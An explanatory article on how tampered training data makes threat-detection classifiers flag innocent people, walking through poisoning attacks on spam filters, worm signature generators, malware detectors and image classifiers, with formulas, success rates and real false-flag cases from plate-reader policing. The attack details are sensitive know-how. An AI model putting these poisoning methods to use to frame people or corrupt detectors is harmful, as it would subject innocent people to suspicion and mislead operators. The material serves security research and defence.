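# Data poisoning of threat-detection classifiers: how tampered training data gets innocent people flagged

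## What is a threat-detection classifier, and how can its training data be turned against the innocent?

A threat-detection classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into "threat" and "no threat". The inputs may be emails, files, network traffic, baggage scans, faces or the movements of a car. Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training examples so that the program makes the errors an attacker wants. The attacker may want it to let a virus or a spam campaign through, or to block harmless mail or mark a harmless person as dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that writes signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter.

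### How the classifier learns

To build a spam filter, a developer collects messages and gives each a label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual search as choosing the rule f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

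Here x is an example and y its label. The function ℓ is the penalty when the rule's output disagrees with the label, ρ measures how complicated the rule is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. The sum runs over every training example and treats planted examples the same as genuine ones. If enough ordinary messages are labeled "spam", the rule with the lowest total penalty will treat ordinary messages as spam.

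A threat-detection classifier usually outputs a score. SpamBayes, a widely studied spam filter, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the word scores into one for the whole message. It compares that score with two thresholds and files the message as spam, legitimate or unsure (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011). Most detectors need only one threshold, the score above which they raise an alert. Lowering it catches more threats but also increases the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged. Poisoning can increase that rate without changing the threshold, because it raises the scores of harmless inputs.

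Operators also retrain these programs from time to time, since spam and malware change. An outsider can exploit this by sending the right material and waiting for operators to collect it for the next round of training. Learning methods generally rely on future inputs resembling past ones, and an attacker who supplies some of the training data can break that assumption.

Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on how much of the training data an attacker would need to control. If the aim is a rule that errs on at most a share ε of inputs, an attacker with complete control over a share β of the training examples can in general defeat that aim once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 1% error, that is one example in 101. The theorem gives reason to worry about 1% contamination, but it describes the worst case and counts errors of every kind, so it does not predict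 how many false alarms a particular filter would produce.

### Where the labels come from

Barreno and colleagues name two ordinary sources of labels. People can sort examples by hand, or engineers can watch what an example does on a test system. Spam filters rely on hand sorting, often by users who mark their own mail. Malware filters can use a test system by running a suspect file on an isolated computer. Both methods are obvious choices for weapon detectors, since staff can outline guns in scans and testers can carry weapons through the machine.

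In police tools, the label is more often a by-product of an official act. Face matching compares a camera image with a gallery of known faces. It recognises people rather than judging them, but when the gallery holds mugshots, being in it works much like a "threat" label. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington objects that police take these pictures at arrest, before any finding of guilt, and that the pictures often stay in the database even when the person turns out to be innocent. Crime forecasting estimates where crime will happen or who is likely to commit it. According to the ACLU of Colorado (2025), such tools often learn from historical records of stops, arrests and searches. Arrest records show where police made arrests, which corresponds only loosely to where crime took place.

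Number-plate cameras do two different jobs. The older one is to compare each passing plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. This requires no learned judgement of danger, and the person who adds a plate to the list is in effect labelling the vehicle. The newer job is to judge vehicles' movements. An Associated Press investigation carried by PBS, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), found that the US Border Patrol runs an algorithm that flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. In February 2025, Flock Safety, which supplies plate cameras to police across the United States, announced a feature that alerts officers when suspect vehicles turn up in several states. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, complained that the public knows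 nothing about the data behind Flock's algorithms, their logic or their error rates.

A later Flock tool has access to arrest records, case files and emergency dispatch logs, according to an August 2026 WIRED investigation excerpted in Drudge Retort's *Flock Has a Powerful New AI Tool for Police*. Flock says it is still testing the product with a small group of police partners. If such tools spread, an officer who writes a false line in a case file could influence software they have never heard of.

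### Poisoning, evasion and the Berkeley taxonomy

Poisoning happens while the classifier is learning. Evasion happens later and leaves the training data alone: someone disguises an input, for instance by misspelling the words in a message that would identify it as spam. While evasion affects the inputs the attacker sends, poisoning changes the classifier's rule, so it can affect people who have never had any contact with the attacker.

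Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks along three axes, which Barreno and colleagues set out in full in 2010:

- **Influence.** A *causative* attack alters the training data. An *exploratory* attack works on the finished classifier.
- **Security violation.** An *integrity* attack lets harmful inputs through. An *availability* attack makes the classifier block harmless ones.
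- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack concerns one particular input, an *indiscriminate* attack a broad class of them. The authors treat this axis as a spectrum, so an attack on one group of people would fall somewhere in the middle.

Poisoning that causes false alarms is therefore a causative availability attack. The paper's example is a "rogue filter". The attacker writes spam that also contains everyday words from legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages as spam, learns to associate the everyday words with spam, and starts to block legitimate mail. Every label is correct, since the planted messages are spam. Researchers carried out attacks of this type on SpamBayes in 2008.

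An attacker can also cause false alarms without poisoning the training data. Barreno and colleagues imagine someone who sends intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, so that a security system applies a sound rule to forged evidence and blocks that computer. They found few of these exploratory attacks aimed at learning systems, and suspected that attackers without access to the training data have easier ways to disrupt a service.

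The meaning of "availability" has since changed. In 2011, Huang and colleagues broadened it to mean so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. NIST counts targeted poisoning as an integrity violation because it shifts predictions towards the attacker's objective. Getting one innocent person flagged is therefore a targeted availability attack in the 2010 scheme and an integrity attack in NIST's. The older usage suits the subject better because it counts a false alarm as a harm even when the rest of the system works perfectly.

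Attackers also differ in how much they control. In label flipping, the attacker gets ordinary examples into the training data with the wrong label, in this case harmless examples labeled "threat". A clean-label attack uses examples whose labels look right to a human checker. A backdoor is a learned link between an output and a feature the attacker chooses, called the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks normally require the attacker to place the trigger in the training data and again in the input when the classifier is used. An attacker who wants to incriminate others might not need the second step if the trigger were something the victims already wear or say.

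### Who would want false alarms?

The motives in the early literature are commercial. Huang and colleagues describe a spammer who wants a filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off and sees the advertisements. They also describe a business owner who wants a competitor's filter to block the orders its customers send by email. Barreno and colleagues describe a merchant who wants a security system to treat visits to a rival's web shop as intrusions.

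Someone with a grudge could try to use the same method to make a detector treat one person, or everyone who attends a certain place of worship, as suspicious. The technical papers show that the method works, but that is weak evidence that anyone has used it this way.

Quotas can also lead officials to invent entries. Prosecutors accused Los Angeles police officers of inventing entries in gang records. An official who does this may not know or care that a classifier will learn from them.

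### False labels without an attack on the classifier

A false or misleading label can have several origins, which differ in who supplied the data and what they intended. In deliberate poisoning, someone supplies data in order to make the classifier err. That person may be an outsider whose emails end up in a training set or a contractor with access to the files. In insider falsification, people whose job is to supply the data knowingly record something untrue, for whatever reason. The two overlap when an officer falsifies records to get somebody flagged.

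Training data can be biased even if nobody has falsified it. The ACLU asks readers to imagine a city where Black people are 67 per cent of the population but account for 85 per cent of vehicle stops and 93 per cent of arrests. A program trained on those arrests could learn to associate Black residents with crime even if every record were accurate, and software that looks for planted examples would find none. These figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from police choices and how much from differences in behaviour, and a classifier trained only on the arrests cannot separate the two either.

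Ordinary errors also get innocent people flagged. A Jaguar Land Rover dealership in Los Angeles reported a manufacturer's plate missing, but the report left out the small digits that distinguished it from similar plates. Flock's network matched the incomplete number to a Range Rover in Minnesota, and four police vehicles surrounded the journalist who was test-driving it, by his account in IBTimes UK's *AI License Plate System Wrongly Tracks Journalist Before Police Surround Range Rover*. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that litigates against government abuses, counted at least 27 stops of innocent people after plate-reader errors since 2018. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns before discovering the mistake. The count is based on press reports and court records, so the true number is probably higher.

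### Why a small rise in false alarms matters

Real threats make up a small share of what a system screens. This share, called the base rate, largely determines how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose a system screens one million people, 100 of whom are real threats, and catches 90 of them.

| | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats caught | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
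| Alerts that are right | about 1 in 12 | about 1 in 57 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The share of alerts that are right is bt / (bt + (1 − b)a), where b is the base rate, t the share of threats caught and a the false-alarm rate. When b is one in ten thousand, harmless people outnumber threats so heavily that most alerts are false unless a is also very small.

An attacker who shifted the system's results from those in the left column to those in the right would bring some 4,000 more innocent people under suspicion, while overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never raised an alert would score 99.99%. An attentive operator could notice that the number of alerts had more than quadrupled, but the change would be harder to spot if the extra false alarms fell on one person or a small group.

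Real systems work on a larger scale than the example. Police in Westchester County, New York, scanned over 16 million plates a week with 480 cameras. Schneier's *Applying AI to License Plate Surveillance* quotes a news article which says that a defence lawyer obtained these figures from the police through a freedom-of-information request. One false alert per thousand scans would produce over 16,000 false alerts a week. A program that scores whole journeys would produce fewer results than one that checks each scan, because one car passes many cameras.

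### Drivers stopped because of their routes

On 26 October 2026 the ACLU published a report by Jay Stanley on how police use number-plate data to pick out drivers. Software joins sightings from many cameras into a travel history and alerts police to patterns it treats as suspicious. An officer may then look for a minor traffic offence to justify a stop. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* quotes Stanley's warning that the algorithms "inevitably sweep in far more innocent people than actual wrongdoers". This is likely for any rare crime, because innocent drivers far outnumber offenders, but nobody can calculate the ratio without published error rates.

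Grace Knowles, a Virginia woman driving to Florida in September 2025, told the ACLU that an officer stopped her for staying too long in the left lane and then questioned her about her travels. He identified himself as an FBI special agent, said that her plate had been flagged for suspicious travel patterns, and showed her a map of sightings. He doubted that she had visited New Orleans because the system had no record of her car there, so she showed him a museum pamphlet. The ACLU has not identified the software, according to Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive*. It says only that she may have been stopped under a programme of this kind, according to Pplware's *Como redes de câmaras inteligentes já ajudam a polícia a identificar condutores*.

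The other prominent case is better established legally, but the technology's role in it is less clear. In March 2022 a deputy in Texas stopped Alek Schott as he drove home from a business trip, claiming he had drifted out of his lane. Dashcam footage contradicted the claim, and the deputy searched his truck and found nothing illegal. On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found that Bexar County had violated Schott's rights and awarded him $76, a dollar for each minute of the stop. His lawyers say that a surveillance system had picked out his journey. But Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025), drawing on testimony and documents, reports that the tip reached the deputy through a WhatsApp group in which state and federal officers discussed vehicles, so the stop may have depended on a person's judgement as well as the cameras.

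Both cases show how a mistaken "suspicious" label can harm a driver, whatever caused the mistake, but neither shows any sign of poisoning. The operators have not disclosed whether their software learns from past cases. If it does, someone could poison it with false cases, but a fixed list of suspicious routes has no training data to corrupt.

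## How did attackers make security filters block legitimate mail and traffic?

Between 2004 and 2008, researchers showed that an outsider could get an organisation's legitimate mail or traffic blocked by sending it the right material. The most thorough test was on email, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), where Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, the word-scoring filter described above, which had over 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation that runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. Their attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers, and the organisation would label every attack message as spam. As with the "rogue filter", that label is correct, so careful labelling gives no protection.

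### How correctly labelled spam misleads the filter

SpamBayes works from four counts. N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The word's raw score is:

N_H · N_S(w) / [N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)]

A score near 1 indicates spam and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The formula doesn't depend on why a word appears, so a spam message that advertises pills and then lists "meeting", "invoice" and "regards" adds one to the spam count of each of those words.

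Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain both words below.

| | Commoner word | Rarer word |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages containing it | 100 | 10 |
| Spam messages containing it, before the attack | 20 | 2 |
| Score before | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Spam messages containing it, after the attack | 121 | 103 |
| Score after | 0.54 | 0.91 |

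The two words, one found in 12 earlier messages and the other in 120, start out as equally good signs of legitimate mail. The attack affects the rarer word more because 101 new sightings outweigh 12 earlier ones more easily than they outweigh 120. Surnames, product names and trade jargon are often rare, and they also make one person's mail recognisable.

SpamBayes next pulls each score towards a preset value, most strongly for words it has rarely seen. It then ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and combines up to 150 of the most informative remaining scores into one score for the message. With the raw scores in the table, the more common word therefore stops counting in a message's favour, while the rarer word counts heavily against it. The filter's two default thresholds are 0.15 and 0.9.

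### Sending the whole dictionary

Nelson and colleagues worked out that adding words to an attack message never weakens the attack, because each added word leaves the scores of the other words unchanged, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would therefore do best to include every possible word. If the attacker knows exactly which message to block, the words in that message are enough.

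They tested the first case, the dictionary attack, on a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the archive of the Enron company. The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The researchers compared three word lists:

- The Aspell list was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words.
- The Usenet list held the 90,000 commonest words from online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. About 61,000 of them were also in the Aspell list.
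- The "optimal" list simulated an attacker who could include every possible word.

The Usenet attack used 101 messages, 1% of the training set, and made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell attack did less damage because real correspondents use words that dictionaries leave out. The optimal attack soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. The authors judged that at 1% contamination most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on, whichever word list the attacker used. They considered "unsure" verdicts on legitimate mail nearly as bad as spam verdicts, since users must either search another folder for those messages or sort them by hand.

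The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training data, as the paper acknowledges, because each attack message was enormous. At 204 messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, and the Aspell attack 7 times. At 1%, half as many attack words would still make up roughly three-quarters of all the words the filter learned from. A limit on message length might have stopped the attack in this form. The paper suggests that an attacker could adapt to checks on size or vocabulary, but does not test this.

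### Blocking one expected message

The focused attack targets a particular email. In a hypothetical example, a contractor wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam that mentions the competing companies, their products and their employees. When the filter trains on that spam, those names become signs of spam, and a rival's bid goes into a folder the client rarely opens.

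For each trial the researchers took an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and picked a legitimate email as the target. They did this for 20 targets. To represent an attacker with partial knowledge, they let the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability of 10%, 30%, 50% or 90%. They then added 300 attack messages. (The paper describes this as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.)

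When attackers guessed 30% of the words in a target, they changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. The reported success rate for a well-informed attacker was 90%. The attack was less effective with fewer messages. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and lowers the others only slightly.

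The focused attack needs a larger share of the messages than the dictionary attack, but its messages can be short. One defence tested against both attacks caught every dictionary message but failed to pick out the focused ones, because the focused attack has little effect on the rest of the victim's mail.

### The argument over "Bayesian poisoning"

The SpamBayes study followed several years of dispute about whether anyone could poison such filters. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, written for the trade journal Virus Bulletin, and noticed that companies' opinions tended to match the products they sold. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said that poisoning worked, while one that sold a Bayesian filter, the kind that learns word probabilities, said it had little effect. Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise Bayesian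 filters, had argued in 2002 that spammers could not guess the words that mark a person's real mail, such as the names of friends. He was discussing spam that tries to get past the filter. The dictionary attack largely avoids the need to guess by including almost every word, and the focused attack suits someone who already knows the victim.

Most of the tests in the review were attempts to get spam delivered. The exception was a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University, where Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, legitimate mail went from about one in six of the messages marked as spam to one in three. The experiment changed the spam in both training and testing,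 so it does not isolate the effect of the poisoned training, but Graham-Cumming took the data to mean that the filter had become biased towards calling messages spam.

His own experiment had the opposite effect. He fed a filter large numbers of spam messages, each containing a single made-up eight-letter word, to dilute the probability attached to every genuine spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages past the filter, and the filter's handling of legitimate mail improved slightly. Poisoned training data causes false alarms only if it resembles what innocent people send, and legitimate mail doesn't contain these made-up words.

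Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". The claim that it is impractical looks weaker after the SpamBayes results, since anyone can send a hundred emails. It may still hold for a large provider that trains on many millions of messages, because an attacker would have to send a lot of mail to make up 1% of them.

### Worm detectors that blocked ordinary traffic

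Some worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread too fast for analysts to write blocking rules by hand. In the mid-2000s, several research groups built systems that wrote these rules, called signatures, automatically. The systems collected suspicious network connections and made signatures from the strings of bytes those connections had in common. But an attacker could send suspicious traffic and so choose some of the data the systems learned from.

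Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to make a system block legitimate traffic on the network it was protecting. One target was Autograph, which treated computers that scan a network for ways in as suspicious. As Nelson and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker's computer first gets itself labelled suspicious and then sends traffic that looks like everyone else's. Autograph writes rules to block that traffic, and the network begins to refuse legitimate connections. The researchers called this an allergy attack because the defence reacts to something harmless.

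One defense is to test every new rule against a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argued that this fails whenever normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they say are common in practice. They designed two attacks that such a check cannot stop and tried them on two newer systems, Polygraph and Hamsa. The attacks would have blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com, the three sites in the study.

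### Decoys and borrowed phrases

Two other papers from 2006 show in more detail how a rule can come to match innocent traffic. Both attack Polygraph, and both concentrate on a version of it that works much like a spam filter. Polygraph keeps one pool of suspicious connections and another of innocent ones, and gives each string of bytes this score:

log [share of suspicious connections containing it / share of innocent connections containing it]

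It adds up the scores of the strings it finds in a new connection and blocks the connection if the total exceeds a threshold.

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, simulated a worm that sends a harmless decoy along with each copy of itself. Both come from the same source, so both end up in the suspicious pool. Each decoy contains overlapping fragments of a phrase that occurs in a modest share of innocent web requests, such as the browser name "Firefox/0.10.1". An innocent request with the full phrase contains every fragment and gets all their scores. The worm contains none of the fragments, so the innocent request can easily score higher.

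In the attackers' best case, the pool held ten copies of the worm and ten decoys. The highest threshold that still caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent requests, and raising it any further let every worm through. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope when 80% of the suspicious pool was ordinary noise, but 50% was enough to defeat it here because the attackers had designed the noise to mislead it.

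The attacker's aim was to protect the worm. Perdisci and colleagues considered even a 1% false alarm rate intolerable in a rule that blocks traffic, so they expected a rule like this to be useless. An operator who kept it anyway, perhaps during a serious outbreak, would block about one innocent request in nine. The researchers did not have Polygraph's code, so they rebuilt the system from its published description.

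The decoys sit among the worms but cannot infect anything, so in effect they carry the wrong label. Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Paragraph* that a defender could keep the decoys out by checking whether a suspicious connection really takes over the software it is sent to. They then described what they called the correlated outlier attack, which needs no decoys because it hides the misleading phrases in the worm.

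To apply their formulas, suppose ten phrases tend to occur together and each appears in 5% of innocent requests. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each phrase then occurs in 30% of worm samples, six times its rate in innocent traffic. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so an innocent request with all ten phrases has a combined ratio of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm gets only 6³, or 216, from its three phrases. If the code the worm needs in order to work occurs in 7 of every 100,000 innocent requests, it multiplies the worm's ratio by about 14,000, to roughly 3 million. The innocent request's ratio is about 20 times as high, so it looks more suspicious than the worm.

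Polygraph chooses a threshold that flags no more than a set share of the innocent pool. If requests with all ten phrases are rarer than that, the system blocks them along with the worm; if they are more common, it misses the worm. Someone who wanted false alarms would therefore do best with phrases typical of a small minority of users, whose blocked requests would stay within the operator's accepted error rate.

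Newsome and colleagues noted that an attacker could choose phrases to block one particular kind of traffic. They thought the same method would work on spam filters, using the jargon of a single profession or the wording of a job offer. They argued this from their formulas, and Nelson and colleagues later observed that Newsome's group had not tried the attack on a real system. However, the similar decoy attack did produce false alarms on recorded web traffic. Automatic worm detectors were not yet widely used in 2006, so these results are better evidence about the learning method than about harm to any actual network.

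### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since shown that attacks of this type work on modern malware detection methods. The best evidence comes from *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a September 2026 preprint by Yang, Wang and colleagues on where training labels come from. Developers who train malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus products, in many cases through VirusTotal, a service that lets anyone submit a file and reports the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus engines.

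Antivirus engines still depend heavily on short, telltale byte sequences, whereas a trained detector usually judges broader properties of a file. A small change can therefore reverse the antivirus result while the file looks almost the same to the detector. Yang and colleagues altered known malware piece by piece to find the bytes each engine relied on. They then copied short sequences of this kind into harmless programs, avoiding the programs' working code where they could. The engines labeled the altered programs as malware. A detector trained on enough of these files learns to treat similar-looking programs as malicious, so it also flags the unaltered original. Yang and colleagues call this attack "defamation".

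The researchers collected about 241,000 Windows programs and trained eight research detectors of several designs. Their targets included 30 harmless programs that every detector had classified correctly before the poisoning. The table gives the share of harmless targets that the poisoned detectors flagged as malware, averaged over all eight.

| Poisoned files per target | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 engines together |
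|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.6% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 71.3% |
| 25 | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 50 | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 87.5% |

A separate test targeted the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus. With labels from Microsoft Defender, five poisoned files caused five of the eight detectors to classify it as malware, and a hundred caused all eight to do so. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malware caught, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

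According to the paper's summary, the attack needs only 0.06% of the training data, but that figure is for one target at the highest dose. The researchers attacked 60 programs at once, the 30 harmless ones and 30 pieces of malware that they wanted the detectors to miss, and the poison for all 60 made up 3.7% of the training data. Their test also made it easy to get a harmless file labelled as malware, because only one of the 13 engines had to flag it.

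The researchers tested that step on the real VirusTotal with 30 altered harmless programs. The average number of engines that flagged a program rose from 0 to 25.9, and dataset builders commonly treat about ten detections as proof of malware. False labels are therefore easy to produce on a live service. However, the researchers put the poisoned files into the training data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many such files a commercial developer would pick up. The antivirus industry has already had public disputes about doctoring harmless files.

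Yang and colleagues credit AndroVenom, an earlier attack on Android apps, with first moving the poisoning to the antivirus stage. It hides malicious files in a part of the app that antivirus engines scan and common detectors ignore, so it works only as long as the detectors ignore that part.

Two other studies of malware detectors offer less direct evidence about false alarms. In the evasion tests in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) altered harmless programs until a detector took them for malware. Three of their eight set-ups succeeded with 84% to 97% of the programs. When they used altered programs to poison training data, they compared detectors at fixed false-alarm rates, so any damage showed up as missed malware. With a tenth of the training data poisoned and false alarms held at 1%, the detector caught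 83.9% of malware if the poison was made from harmless programs and 86.1% if it was made from malware. An operator who didn't adjust the detection threshold might have seen more false alarms, but the experiment did not measure that.

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tried the crudest method, reversing labels at random. They flipped the labels on 10% and then 20% of the training files and retrained eight kinds of detector. For logistic regression, a standard method, precision on new files fell from 92% to 81% and then to 75%. An attacker who wanted false alarms would only relabel harmless files as malware, but this study also relabelled malware as harmless, so the drop in precision cannot be attributed to the mislabelled harmless files.

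### Intrusion detectors and chatbot filters

Intrusion detectors, like the worm systems, look for attacks in network traffic, but recent work on them deals less with innocent traffic. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, far less than the SpamBayes attacks used, while results on clean traffic stayed close to normal. However, a backdoor would cause false alarms only if the attacker trained the detector to treat the trigger as a threat and harmless traffic happened to contain it. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares four ways of poisoning detectors for internet-connected devices and rates label flipping as the easiest to spot. It focuses on how poisoning blurs the line between hostile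 and normal traffic, which can make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless traffic.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) has the clearest recent result on false alarms outside malware. Poisoning 1% of the training data for a filter that screens what people type into chatbots was enough to make it flag harmless requests.

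## Can an attack single out one person or one kind of message?

The focused attack on SpamBayes blocked one expected email, and the "defamation" attack on malware detectors got particular harmless programs flagged. In both cases the attacker fed the classifier material that resembled the target and was labeled a threat. This is harder with photographs, because anyone checking the labels would notice one man's picture labeled with another man's name. In 2018 researchers found a way to target a single image using only correctly labeled pictures.

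### How one altered photograph changes a verdict

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers that turn it into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses those features to choose a class. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. The attack exploits this in four steps:

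1. The attacker chooses a target, an image that the network currently classifies correctly.
2. The attacker takes a base image that really belongs to the class where the target should end up. To cause a false alarm, this would be a true example of a threat.
3. The attacker changes the base image's pixels slightly until its features nearly match the target's. A human checker still sees the base image and gives it the correct label.
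4. The operator trains the network on data that include the altered image. Training moves the boundary between the classes until this image falls on the side its label calls for, and the target crosses over with it.

To make the altered image, or poison, the attacker searches for the image x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base image and f(x) is the list of features for x. The first term measures how far the features of x are from the target's, and the second measures how far its pixels are from the base image's. A larger β gives a more natural-looking picture. The search alternates between a small step that brings the features closer to the target's and one that pulls the pixels back towards the base image. The attacker needs a copy of the network to compute f, but doesn't need to see the training data. Having a copy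 is a realistic assumption when developers build on well-known networks that anyone can download.

Developers with little data often take an already trained network and retrain only its last layer. The features f then stay fixed, and the last layer takes their weighted sum, with weights w. The scores of the poison p and the target t can therefore differ by at most ‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖. If the features nearly match, a last layer that puts the poison in the base class will usually put the target there too.

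Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a publicly available network that they retrained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned photograph. The network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect anything.

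The researchers warned that a perfect record is not generally possible. The last layer of their network had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. A larger training set would make such a fit harder.

### Training the whole network

One poisoned example is not enough when the developer retrains every layer, because the features can change too. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a small network and a standard set of tiny photographs. They altered a frog picture so that its features matched those of an airplane. During training, the early layers changed until the altered frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes.

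The researchers then made about 50 poisons from different base images and laid a faint copy of the target over each one, at 20% or 30% opacity. The network could keep the target in its own class only by finding features that separated it from all 50 at once, and it often failed. In a test of making the network classify a bird as a dog, about 60% of attacks succeeded.

The attack worked more often on unusual targets. When the researchers tried to pass off airplanes as frogs, they succeeded with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and with 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. If the same were true of faces, people who look unlike most of the training data would be the easiest to incriminate. But the network was weak, and classified only 74.5% of new images correctly even without poison.

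### A face at a guarded entrance

Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system at a staffed security desk. Guards can stop visitors from wearing anything that might confuse the camera, which makes evasion difficult, but poisoning does not require the visitor to do anything.

Suppose the system learns to recognise people banned from a building, using labelled photographs collected from the web. Someone posts a picture of a banned man, altered so that the network's features for it match those of a particular employee. The operator collects the picture and retrains the system on it. The next time the employee arrives, looking the way she always does, the system identifies her as the banned man. A guard checking the training pictures would find only a correctly named photograph of the man.

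The researchers did not test this on faces, and later evidence suggests it would be difficult. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated the Poison Frogs attack and then showed the poisoned network a mirror image of the target. The attack succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 92% for the original image. A camera never captures the same picture of an employee twice, and a new angle or different lighting could easily change her image as much as mirroring does. An attacker would probably have to prepare for many views of her face.

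The example also assumes that the system retrains on labelled faces. A face-matching system can add a picture to its gallery without retraining. The altered photograph could in principle match the employee directly, because its features resemble hers, but neither study tested this.

### How much success depends on the test

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that convenient test conditions had inflated published success rates, so they rebuilt several attacks and changed one condition at a time, running 100 trials for each. Poison Frogs succeeded in 92% of trials under conditions close to the original ones. When the researchers trained the network as most developers do, with a different training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, success fell to 51%. It fell below 20% when the victim used a different network design from the one the attacker had prepared for.

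They also found that some "clean" poisons would not fool a human checker, including an image in which a cat had become unrecognisable. They therefore set up a standard test in which no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The table gives the success rates for Poison Frogs and two newer attacks, first on CIFAR-10 and then on TinyImageNet, which are both collections of small photographs.

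| | Poison Frogs | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, attacker knows the network | 22% / 49% | 85% / 100% | not tested |
| Last layer only, attacker does not know it | 7% / 2% | 8.5% / 10.5% | not tested |
| Whole network trained from scratch | 1.3% / 4% | 2.3% / 44% | 26% / 32% |

Poison Frogs almost never works on a network trained from scratch, even with the 500 poisoned images used in the CIFAR-10 test. Witches' Brew works about a quarter to a third of the time, which might be enough for someone with a grudge who can tolerate failure. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones are a cause for concern.

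### What the attacker needs to know

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, studied how well a targeted attack works when the attacker has only partial knowledge and control. They varied which features the attacker knows about, whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm, how much of the training data the attacker has, and which features the attacker can change. Their attack, StingRay, starts with examples that already have the desired label and gives them some of the target's features. It discards any example that would noticeably worsen the classifier's other results.

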